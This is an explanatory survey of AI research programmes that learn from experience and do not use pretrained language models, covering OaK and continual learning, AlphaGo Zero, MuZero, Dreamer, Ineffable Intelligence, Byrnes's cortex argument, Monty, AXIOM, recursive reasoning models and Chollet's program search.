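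Planning then takes very few steps. Suppose a delivery robot's model predicts that it will lose 3 points by taking the lift and end in a state worth 10, or lose 1 point by taking the ramp and end in a state worth 7. Ignoring the discount, the lift totals 7 points and the ramp 6, so the robot takes the lift without simulating thousands of wheel movements. H-JEPA's higher levels also reduce the number of planning steps, but each of their steps covers a fixed length of time, whereas an option lasts as long as the skill takes.

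### The Alberta Plan and OaK

Sutton wants all of these parts to keep learning for as long as the agent exists. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which he wrote with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, sets out a twelve-step research programme. The plan's agent has no separate training phase or prepared data set. It receives observations and rewards, acts, and learns a little at every moment. Golob's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research* (2023) reported that Sutton was forming a non-profit to pursue the plan.

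The eleventh step is an architecture called OaK, short for options and knowledge. According to the summary of Sutton's talk in *The OaK Architecture* (Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, 2025), OaK adds three things to reinforcement learning with a learned model: every component learns continually; every weight has its own step size (the α in the update above), which the agent also learns; and the agent keeps creating its own abstractions.

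Separate step sizes for each weight let an agent change some knowledge quickly while preserving the rest. A small step size keeps a few hours of unusual data from greatly changing a weight that has been reliable for years. The agent forms abstractions in a cycle. It first constructs a feature, such as a signal that it is holding a mug, without a programmer having to choose that feature in advance. It then sets itself the subproblem of making the feature occur, and solving it produces a new option, or skill, for picking up a mug. The agent learns a model of what the option does and plans with that model, and the skill provides material for new features.

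galtay's notes on the talk list eight OaK processes that would run in parallel, with Sutton's estimate of progress on each. The ratings range from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal", and one is for work that would be finished if researchers could do continual deep learning. OaK is therefore a design, as LeCun's architecture was in 2022, and it depends on continual learning, an ability ordinary neural networks lack.

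### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones

A network that learns one task and then another usually gets worse at the first. Training on the second task changes weights that the first relied on, and the new data doesn't correct the resulting errors. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Pretraining avoids most of it by mixing all subjects together, and later training often mixes in old examples for the same reason. But an agent that learns throughout its life can't replay all its past experience every day.

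Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), using a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In each task, a network had to learn to tell two categories apart and was tested on new photographs from both. For each new pair, the researchers gave the network a new output layer but kept the rest of its weights.

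The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder than early ones. Accuracy still fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. In another experiment, a standard reinforcement learning method trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the experimenters changed the friction of the ground at intervals. This method also became steadily worse at adapting.

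Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the networks had gone "dead", giving zero whatever the input, that weights had grown large, and that the remaining units had become less varied. A new network has none of these problems because its weights are random and small. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, continually restores a little of that randomness. It tracks how much each unit contributes to the output and regularly replaces a tiny share of the lowest contributors with new random units. Networks that used it kept learning through thousands of tasks without the decline in learning.

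The result is convincing for the networks tested, which were small. It also matters for reuse, because heavily trained weights may be a worse starting point for a lifetime of learning than random ones. But continual backpropagation replaces only the least useful units, so a developer could presumably apply it to a copied network and keep most of what it had learned.

Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to the summary of his interview in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The *Nature* experiments don't establish that. They measured how well a network learned each new pair without retesting it on the old ones, so a network could pass every test while remembering only its current task.

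### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Advocates of learning without human data have one outstanding precedent, which comes from Go, though the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol still relied on human knowledge in several ways. DeepMind first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, until it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. The network then improved by playing against itself, and DeepMind used those games to train another network to estimate who was winning. When AlphaGo searched through possible continuations during a match, it used the original imitation network to suggest moves, because that network's suggestions were more varied than those of the stronger, self-trained version. Engineers had also designed inputs that encoded tactical facts about the board.

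Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed all of this in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. It received the rules, the positions of the stones and the recent moves, but no information about good play. A single network assigned a probability to each move and estimated the chance of winning.

To choose a move, the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network. The search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the network suggests at first glance. The program played one of those moves, continued until the game ended, and then trained the network in two ways. It shifted the move probabilities toward the ones that the search had found, and it shifted the winning estimates toward the actual result. A better network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. (The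 estimates here learn from the final result, not from the next estimate as in the temporal-difference update.)

The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program by 100 games to none. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own. It learned ladders late in training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences in their first lessons.

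In the same paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. That network started stronger and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught version was beating it within a day. This is strong evidence that experience can go beyond imitation in Go. The imitating network was never trained further on its own games, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether starting from human games harms a system that later learns by self-play.

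Another program, AlphaGo Master, comes closer to answering that question because it used nearly the same learning method and network design as Zero but began by training on human games. The programs' Elo ratings are listed below. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Start of training | Hand-designed inputs | Network | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Yes | Older design, separate networks | 3,739 |
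| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Yes | Newer design, one network | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Random weights | No | Newer design, one network | 5,185 |

In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin attribute the whole rise in rating, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000, to removing human pretraining and learning purely through self-play. They are partners at Sequoia, which has invested in Silver's new company. The ratings don't support their claim, because Master gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points while still starting from human games. Other tests in the AlphaGo Zero paper indicate that the new network design alone added over a thousand points. Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, but it also dropped the hand-designed inputs, so its advantage can't be attributed solely to removing the human games. The experiment does show that in Go, a system can learn without human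 examples and end up at least as strong.

### What Go makes easy

Go has exact rules, so a program can simulate it perfectly with little computation, and nobody disputes the final score. Few real problems have any of these advantages. A robot, a health adviser or a chemist can't gather experience as fast as a program can play simulated Go. If each of those 4.9 million training games had taken an hour, as a quick game between people might, playing them one after another would have taken about 560 years.

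Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" between simulations with precisely defined rewards and open-ended reality, and say this is why the field turned to human data. They also accept that gaining experience in the physical world takes time, and give drug trials as an example.

Self-play can leave a program with serious weaknesses even in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that had learned by self-play, like AlphaGo Zero. The opponent was otherwise a weak player, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by building a kind of encircled group that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's millions of self-play games presumably included few like these, because a sensible opponent doesn't play that way.

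StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which players see only part of the map, makes the precedent look less general. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, another of Silver's projects. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games, which made it better than about 84 percent of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8 percent of them. When the team removed the human data, results were far worse. An agent that starts with random actions almost never finds a workable strategy in StarCraft, so it has little success to learn from. OpenAI Five did learn Dota 2, a game of similar complexity, without human games, but its designers supplied human knowledge through many small rewards along the way.

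The advocates reply that conditions have changed since then. Agents can now run code, operate a computer and control laboratory instruments, so they can act where people want results. Silver and Sutton also think rewards are plentiful, and list profit, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels among many possible signals. This answers part of the objection. An agent that writes software can get quick, cheap and fairly clear feedback by running it. An agent that tries to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere also has a clear measure, but the level may take years to change, and so many other things affect it that the agent would struggle to tell what its own action had done.

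### Learning inside a learned model

If simulation makes games easy, an agent might learn its own simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) presents MuZero, which does this with three networks. One turns the observation into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and the reward for a given action, and the third predicts good moves and the value of the position. MuZero searches through these predicted states as AlphaGo Zero searches through real positions.

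MuZero matched the playing strength of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, in Go, chess and shogi, although it planned without access to the rules. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, where AlphaGo Zero's method could not be used because nobody had a neat set of rules to search with. Like a JEPA, MuZero doesn't need to predict pixels. It avoids representation collapse differently, because the rewards and results it must predict come from outside the network. But its model covers only what matters for one game's score, so MuZero would need more training if the scoring changed.

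Dreamer goes further in replacing real practice. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that learns a world model from its own play and improves its behaviour by practising on short sequences that the model generates. They used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, whereas most reinforcement learning methods need tuning for each task. Dreamer was the first system to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. A player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep before reaching a diamond. The researchers helped by rewarding the agent at each of twelve stages and making blocks quicker to break.

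Dreamer's world model reconstructs the image, which LeCun advises against. Performance fell more when Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues stopped the model from learning through reconstruction than when they stopped it from learning through rewards. This fits LeCun's view that rewards alone carry too little information to teach a system about the world, though it goes against his advice on what to predict.

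MuZero and Dreamer weaken the objection that agents must be given exact rules, but both still need a great deal of practice. MuZero learned from millions of games in a real simulator, and Dreamer took tens of millions of steps in Minecraft. Their learned models made better use of that experience. Nobody has shown that such a model could be built the same way for an office, a hospital or a scientific field.

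### A learning rule that a machine discovered

People designed the update rules in all these systems. Junhyuk Oh, Farquhar and colleagues instead used a machine to find an update rule, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). Silver was the project's senior researcher.

In one experiment, many agents were trained across many games. Each agent chose actions and also made extra predictions that had no predefined meaning. A separate network used the agent's recent experience to set targets for both, and the agent updated its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. This network replaced a handwritten rule such as the temporal-difference update. An outer loop gradually adjusted the network to increase the reward that agents collected over their lifetimes.

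A learning rule discovered on the 57 Atari games beat existing methods on those games, including MuZero. It also did well on games not used to discover it, and a rule discovered on a wider range of environments transferred better to new ones. The blog onepercentrule's report that the system outperformed every reinforcement learning algorithm people had created is about right for the Atari benchmark. But a rule that works well for learning video games may not suit chemistry, and people still designed the outer loop.

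An agent that uses the discovered learning rule is hard to classify as either starting from zero or reusing earlier work. It can begin with random weights, no human data and no inherited knowledge, but it still benefits from the compute used to find the rule.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence in London (Fortune, 2026). The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round to date, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026). Huang and Lin describe its plan as "No pre-training. No imitation."

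In its company description at the end of a June press release from Google Cloud (2026), Ineffable says it will build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, "without relying on human data". It expects the system to rediscover and then surpass language, science, mathematics and technology. Strictly read, this would allow a developer to pretrain a network on experience that other agents had generated in simulation, but not to use a pretrained language model, which is trained on human data. Based on its stated aims, Ineffable is the clearest case so far of a well-funded company that intends to take nothing from existing models.

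Human knowledge could still enter through the design of the environment. Huang and Lin write of an agent learning "in a world built to teach it", and someone has to decide what that world contains and rewards. Rediscovering language is an especially odd goal, because a group of agents might well invent a way to communicate but would have no reason to arrive at English, and people would need some way to understand them. Silver and Sutton themselves warn that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

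So far, Ineffable has announced money, staff and chips. Its agreement with Google Cloud provides a large cluster of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. According to the release, Ineffable's system must generate experience and learn from it at the same time. Neither the release nor Kahn's article in September describes an experiment or a result. Kahn reports that the company confirmed its new hires but declined to say more. The hires include Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on agents that learned to cooperate and compete in a capture-the-flag video game. Kahn infers that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research. Judging by the hires, the team's experience is mostly in simulated games. Three of them worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know first-hand how much human data can help.

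### Oak Lab and Keen Technologies

BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, and that the lab hopes eventually to run an agent on 20 watts. A human brain uses about the same amount of power. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas".

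This separates him from his co-author. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. The two companies also seem to disagree about where experience should come from. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and must keep changing. According to the Sequoia summary, they also consider synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, a superlearner trained in a simulated world will learn the simulator's simplifications, and no amount of computing will correct them. But simulation can give an agent centuries of practice in a week, so an agent confined to real time will fall far behind if they are wrong.

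Sutton and Javed came from Keen Technologies, the company of the video game programmer John Carmack. It began with $20 million, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*. Its best-known public work is a small test of moving from simulation to reality, which Carmack presented in May 2025. An agent learned to play Atari games on a real console, with a camera pointed at the screen and a motor moving the joystick. Simulated games usually wait for the agent to decide, but the console keeps running, and the camera and motor add further delay. Carmack reported that methods tuned on simulated games performed badly under these conditions. It was also hard to read the score reliably from the screen, whereas a simulator provides it directly.

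## Brain-inspired learning systems

Sutton and Silver take the idea of learning by trial and error from animals, but they borrow few details from the brain. Other researchers want to find the brain's own learning method, or at least copy parts of it. Steven Byrnes makes the broadest case that such a method exists, though he has not built one. Others have built small systems that use no pretrained language model. These systems recognise household objects, play simple video games and solve puzzles.

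### Byrnes's argument from the cortex

People use the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, for vision, language, planning and much else. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts from random connections.

He notes that people invented farming, science and computers with one unmodified brain design, although none of these has an obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. He concludes that at least one algorithm can master new fields without an engineer adapting it to each. This algorithm must be fairly simple, he argues, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome and because little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He also argues that nobody has found it yet, since neuroscientists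 have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and simulations based on those theories are only toy models. A correct and complete theory, he reasons, would yield a simulation that could do everything the cortex does, including founding a company.

It is hard to dispute that people are proof of what some algorithm can do. But we can't infer from this how the brain's method differs from existing ones, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that nobody has found that method. The toy simulations are weaker evidence for this claim than they seem. A language model trained on a single laptop would also be a toy, so an unimpressive simulation could mean either that the theory is wrong or that it is right and needs more computing power. Byrnes can dismiss the second possibility only because he believes a gaming graphics card would be enough for human-level learning,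 a separate estimate that is itself disputed.

Byrnes also argues that children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. A commenter replied with a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which networks that started from random weights in a shared environment developed signals with consistent meanings. Byrnes answered that those networks have almost nothing in common with language models, because they didn't learn by imitation. That is fair, but the experiment used ordinary neural networks, which suggests that at least part of the difference comes from how developers train a network and wouldn't require an undiscovered algorithm.

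### Whether the missing part is in the cortex

Several commenters doubt that the cortex has what language models lack. One, who had modelled the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex that help select actions), thinks the cortex builds a large predictive model of the world, roughly as a transformer does. On this view, language models mainly lack a counterpart to the areas below the cortex, and the successor would be a language model with extra parts attached.

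Another commenter noted that several newer network designs, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match transformers without clearly beating them. He took this as a sign that most gains come from scale and that there is no better design to find. Someone else replied that the limit could come from whatever these designs have in common. Developers train all of them to predict text by gradually adjusting their weights, so their similar performance is weak evidence about methods that learn differently.

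The brain learns in more than one place. Commenters pointed out that learning to blink at a signal depends on the cerebellum, and learning to fear one depends on the amygdala. Byrnes accepts that the cortex works with other structures, but replies that AI researchers already know what those structures contribute, such as temporal-difference learning, and use it where it helps. If he is right, adding more counterparts of those structures to a language model would help little. Even then, the cortex might not do anything a transformer can't, and neither side proposes an experiment to settle whether it does.

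The claim that the algorithm is simple has some support. One commenter put the DNA that codes for the brain at about a megabyte, against more than a gigabyte of source code for the computing centres that run language models. Byrnes adds that much of the brain's design, such as the instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting, has nothing to do with intelligence. But a short algorithm can take a long time to find. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet it took many years of research to develop.

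Another objection is that evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers who find the first few should get a weaker but working system, and finding the rest might take just as long. Another commenter answered that someone copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Both could be true, because researchers needn't discover the parts in the order evolution added them.

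Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early versions of a brain-like method with language models, or to train them partly on human data even if the brain learns differently. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because someone who automatically repeats what others say learns less than someone who notices that they don't understand and asks. That may be true of the finished method, but Greenblatt's prediction only requires that developers find imitation useful along the way. Imitation helped AlphaStar, which did far worse without human games. If Greenblatt is right, the first useful brain-like systems, unlike the brain, may not start from zero.

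Byrnes hopes the search keeps failing for now. He worries about researchers who present alternatives to language models as more controllable or robust, though he thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken. Weak results don't reassure him, because he expects the method to look irrelevant until shortly before it surpasses people. His forecast is hard to test because he would expect the same unimpressive systems whether success was two years away or twenty.

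### Monty: learning objects by moving over them

The systems described below use brain-inspired algorithms and run on ordinary processors. Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips have circuits based on features of the brain, for example passing brief pulses between units as neurons do. A developer can use either the algorithms or the chips alone, and a chip that saves energy wouldn't by itself improve how a system learns.

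Monty is an attempt to implement a theory of the cortex in software. It is named after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of one unit, the cortical column. Jeff Hawkins and his colleagues added that each column learns whole objects by tracking how a sensor, such as a fingertip, moves over them. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes their design, in which software units called learning modules act as columns. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first measurements of how well this works.

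Monty's sensor sees only a small patch of an object at a time. For the centre of each patch, it reports the location, the direction in which the surface faces and bends, and details such as colour. The learning module files this report in a three-dimensional coordinate system that belongs to the object. Its model of a mug is just a set of points,

mug = {(*x*₁, *R*₁, *n*₁), (*x*₂, *R*₂, *n*₂), …}

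where *x* is a location on the mug, *R* the orientation of the surface there and *n* the other details. To learn something new, Monty adds a point. It doesn't calculate an error and pass corrections back through a network, and the points it stored earlier stay as they were. In these experiments, the software also told Monty the name and rotation of each object while it was learning.

To recognise an object, Monty keeps a list of hypotheses. Each one specifies an object, the way it is turned, and where on it the sensor is, together with a score for the evidence so far. When the sensor moves by *v*, Monty updates the supposed location under each hypothesis:

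*x*_new = *x*_old + *Q*⁻¹*v*

Here *Q* is the supposed rotation of the object, and *Q*⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. Monty then compares what the sensor detects with what the model has stored near that location. Suppose the sensor touches a curved wall, which could belong to a mug or a soup can, then moves sideways to a handle. Only the mug's model has matching points there, so the mug scores higher. A matching colour can raise a score, but only a mismatch in shape can lower it, so Monty relies mostly on shape.

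Monty can also direct its sensor by lining up its two leading hypotheses and moving to where their shapes differ most, which for the mug and the can is the handle. Learning modules that sense different patches can also share their hypotheses, after correcting for the distance between the patches. Leadholm and colleagues found that this sharing, which they call voting, reduced the number of movements needed without much effect on accuracy.

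In a simulator, Monty learned 77 household objects from 14 rotations of each. In tests, it identified 98.6 percent of the objects in rotations it had already seen and 93 percent in new ones. With new rotations and sensor noise, it identified 88.1 percent, and it still identified 73.1 percent when every object was also the same shade of blue.

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, which apply the language model's network design to images. After a single view of each object, Monty named about half of them correctly, against about 30 percent for a transformer trained from zero. Only a transformer pretrained on 14 million images learned to name the objects as quickly as Monty, and it was still worse at judging their orientation. In another test, the systems learned the 77 objects one after another, without returning to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly,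 while the transformer showed catastrophic forgetting.

These are good results for such a small system, but Monty had advantages. Its designers built three-dimensional geometry into it, whereas the transformer had to learn from pictures how objects look when turned. The test of forgetting also let training change all of the transformer's weights for each new object. A developer could instead freeze a pretrained network and, much as Monty does, store its representation of each new object in a list, which would overwrite nothing. Leadholm and colleagues didn't test that alternative.

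To learn the household objects, the pretrained transformer used about 528 million times as much compute, measured in FLOP, as Monty did. Almost all of the difference comes from pretraining, in which the transformer went through 14 million images 90 times. Adapting it to the objects took 25 passes through 1,078 images. If each image takes the same compute to process, as the paper's method assumes, pretraining took about 47,000 times as much compute as the adaptation. Someone who already had the pretrained weights would therefore use about 11,000 times as much compute as Monty. By the same arithmetic, the transformer trained from zero used about 34,000 times as much as Monty.

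Monty needs little compute to learn by any of these counts, but the size of its advantage depends mostly on whether the inherited compute is included. The two systems also differ in ability, since pretraining taught the transformer to distinguish more than 21,000 categories and Monty has learned only 77 objects. The work of recognising an object grows in proportion to the number Monty has learned, so with 21,000 objects each recognition would take about 270 times as much work. Leadholm and colleagues hope to reduce this by letting objects share parts.

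Monty's developers acknowledge that the work is at an early stage. Monty doesn't yet handle objects that move, objects made up of other objects, or actions that change its surroundings. The underlying theory holds that the cortex uses the same kind of coordinate system for everything, including mathematics and ideas about society. Mugs and cans have a layout in space, so they are about the easiest test of that theory. Success with them gives little reason to expect the method to extend to a proof or a legal argument.

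### AXIOM: a world made of objects

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing agent whose developers, most of them at the company Verses, start from a theory called active inference. According to this theory, a brain keeps a model of what causes its sensations and revises the model to make them less surprising. The surprise of an observation *y* is −log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability the model assigned to it. With natural logarithms, an event given a 50 percent chance has a surprise of 0.7, and one given a 1 percent chance has a surprise of 4.6. Exact surprise is usually too hard to calculate, so the agent reduces free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise.

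AXIOM assumes from the outset that the world consists of objects. It has four parts, each of which sorts things into groups:

- One assigns every pixel to an object, which it describes by position, colour and size.
- Another sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that whatever AXIOM learns about one ball applies to all similar balls.
- A third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that any object can follow.
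- The last predicts which motion an object will follow next, and whether a reward will come, from the player's action and the nearest other object.

Each motion in the library is a linear rule, *x*_next = *Dx* + *b*, where *x* describes the object and *D* and *b* are learned numbers. A few such rules can describe a whole game. A rule for steady falling moves an object down by the same amount at every step. When a ball comes close to a paddle, the last part can switch the ball to a rule that moves it upward.

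AXIOM learns from one frame at a time. It adds a new group when none of its existing groups fits the data, and occasionally merges groups that do the same job. It doesn't gradually adjust weights, as ordinary networks do in training, or store old frames for practice. It tracks the uncertainty in each part of its model, so it can choose actions partly for the information they would provide. If colours change in the middle of a game, it can match the new-looking objects to types already in its model without relearning how they move.

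The developers tested it on ten games they designed themselves, with 10,000 steps of play in each. They report that it outperformed popular deep reinforcement learning methods within that limit. Dreamer needed far more practice than that in Minecraft, but Minecraft is a far more complicated game.

AXIOM's speed comes largely from assumptions that suit these games. Every object is a patch of a single colour that moves smoothly and rarely touches anything else, and the developers kept the graphics simple so they could concentrate on how things move. Photographs of real scenes don't divide so neatly into coloured patches. AXIOM could also score higher on most games when people set the distance at which objects start to affect each other separately for each game than when it had to learn that distance. The developers acknowledge that they haven't tried it on the complicated control tasks common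 in reinforcement learning. So far, AXIOM shows that an agent with the right assumptions can learn very quickly, but it's unclear where the right assumptions for more complicated environments would come from.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its smaller successor

Researchers have examined whether the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works because it resembles the brain. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) calls the design brain-inspired because parts of the brain work at different speeds and higher areas guide lower ones. The model has two modules. The lower one runs several cycles for each cycle of the higher one, so the higher module can set a direction while the lower one works out details.

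The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million weights, and its developers trained it on only about 1,000 examples for each kind of problem. They report that it solved difficult Sudoku puzzles, mazes and ARC puzzles. An ARC puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. All three kinds of problem were hard for the language models of the time, though language models have since improved a great deal on ARC. The developers also describe the design as a step toward universal computation, but many simple systems can in principle carry out any computation, and that ability is little evidence of what they can learn to do.

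In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC benchmarks, published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis of which parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) were responsible for its score. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) summarises work of this kind and says the gains may come largely from recurrence (running the same network repeatedly on its own output) and not from the explicit hierarchy. If this is right, the hierarchy contributed little, and the model did well because it could keep revising its answer.

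Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau went further in *Less is More* (2025) and replaced the two modules with one very small network, the Tiny Recursive Model. It works with three things: the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y*, and a set of working notes *z*, which are numbers that only the network uses. Each round has two stages:

*z* ← net(*x*, *y*, *z*), repeated several times

*y* ← net(*y*, *z*)

The network first improves its notes, then uses them to improve the answer. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, so it can correct earlier mistakes. A language model that writes out its reasoning also revises its work in steps, but in words, while this network revises a whole grid at once.

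The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, about a quarter as many as its predecessor. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition. The paper on the model won first place among the competition's paper awards. Although the two benchmarks test the same kind of ability, what the network learned about the earlier puzzles helped much less when the rules became more complicated.

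*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a small network can still need a lot of computation. Reusing the same weights saves memory but little computation. For example, a two-layer network that updates its notes six times and its answer once per round makes 224 passes through a layer over 16 rounds to produce a single answer. The usual procedure on ARC multiplies this number, because the software gives the model many altered versions of each puzzle, such as rotated ones or ones with the colours swapped, then converts the answers back and picks the most common ones.

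Researchers still study these models but refer to the brain less and less. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) groups the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with the Tiny Recursive Model under a name that refers only to their repeated use of one operation. Papers cited in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) explain this repetition with ideas from reinforcement learning and the mathematics of dynamical systems.

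All this counts against one idea taken from the brain, on one kind of puzzle, and doesn't show that the brain is a poor guide in general. Recurrence is also common in the brain, so someone could argue that imitating the brain did help the developers, but through a different feature from the one they credited. But engineers were using recurrent networks long before this, including the LSTMs that transformers displaced, and wouldn't have needed neuroscience to try another. The same difficulty applies to Monty. Leadholm and colleagues note that its way of recognising objects closely resembles methods roboticists use to locate a robot on a map. The brain may well have led them to a good design, but to know whether it offers something that engineers lack, they would need to find a feature that only neuroscience suggested and show that the system does worse without it.

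## Learning by searching for programs

The small recursive networks did well on puzzles that François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published in 2019 because he thought they would expose what neural networks lack. Chollet argues that an intelligent system should explain what it sees with short programs. When a system finds such a program, the results are often excellent, but there are far too many possible programs to try them all. So far, the most successful way to narrow the search has been to let a pretrained language model propose programs.

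### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence. A developer can buy skill with enough training data, or by writing the solution into the software, so a high score at Go tells us little about how the same system would cope with a game nobody had prepared it for. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its refinements, his formula rates a system on each task by

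difficulty of the generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and averages the result over many tasks. If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after five rounds and the other after five hundred, the first counts as more intelligent, unless she already knew a similar game.

This measure is hard to apply to a language model. If everything in its training text counts as experience, the denominator is so large that no performance could earn a good rating. If only relevant text counts, somebody has to decide what is relevant. People pose a similar problem because evolution prepared them for some tasks, so Chollet's tests rely only on knowledge that everyone shares. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, his puzzles assume only notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children usually have before the age of four.

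Chollet also thinks a learner should produce programs. Training an ordinary network amounts to fitting a very flexible curve to the examples. The curve is usually reliable near those examples, but nothing constrains it far from them. A short program can be correct for every input. For example, a procedure that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order works for three numbers and for three million, while a network trained on lists of three numbers isn't guaranteed to sort longer ones.

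This argument is strongest where exact rules exist. Nobody has found a short program that recognises a dog in a photograph, and perhaps there isn't one. Chollet accepts this. For most of his career he has proposed using fitted curves for perception and intuition, and programs for reasoning.

### A puzzle worked from examples to program

The puzzle below is in the style of ARC but smaller than a real one. The digits stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell.

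```
             Input      Output

Example 1    1 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 1

Example 2    1 2 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 1
             0 0 0      0 0 2

Test         0 3 0        ?
             0 0 0
             4 0 0
```

Suppose a solver can mirror the grid left to right, mirror it top to bottom, rotate it a quarter turn clockwise, or let every coloured cell fall to the bottom of its column. None of these four operations solves the first example alone, so the solver tries all 4 × 4 = 16 programs of two steps. Eight of them fit the first example, including two quarter turns in a row. Only one of the eight also fits the second example, and it rotates the grid and then lets the cells fall. The rotation moves the top row into the right-hand column, and the two coloured cells then drop by one place. The same program puts the test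 puzzle's 4 in the bottom left corner and its 3 in the bottom right.

Two examples were enough because the solver considered only short programs. The principle behind this preference is minimum description length, which favours the explanation with the smallest total of

length of the program + length of whatever the program leaves unexplained.

Writing down the winning program takes 4 bits, because it involves two choices among four operations, at 2 bits each. Storing the two output grids cell by cell would take about 60 bits and would not help solve the test.

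But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If the solver had no operation for falling, describing the same rule would take many more steps, and some wrong rule might then be shorter. The choice of operations therefore contains a good deal of knowledge, which in this case came from the person who wrote the puzzle.

### Why blind search fails

A solver with *b* operations can build *b*ⁿ programs of *n* steps. The table shows how long a computer that tests a million programs a second would take to try them all.

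| Search | Programs to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 100 operations | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 5 steps, 100 operations | 10¹⁰ | under 3 hours |
| 10 steps, 100 operations | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |
| 10 steps, with a guide that leaves 5 operations per step | about 10⁷ | about 10 seconds |
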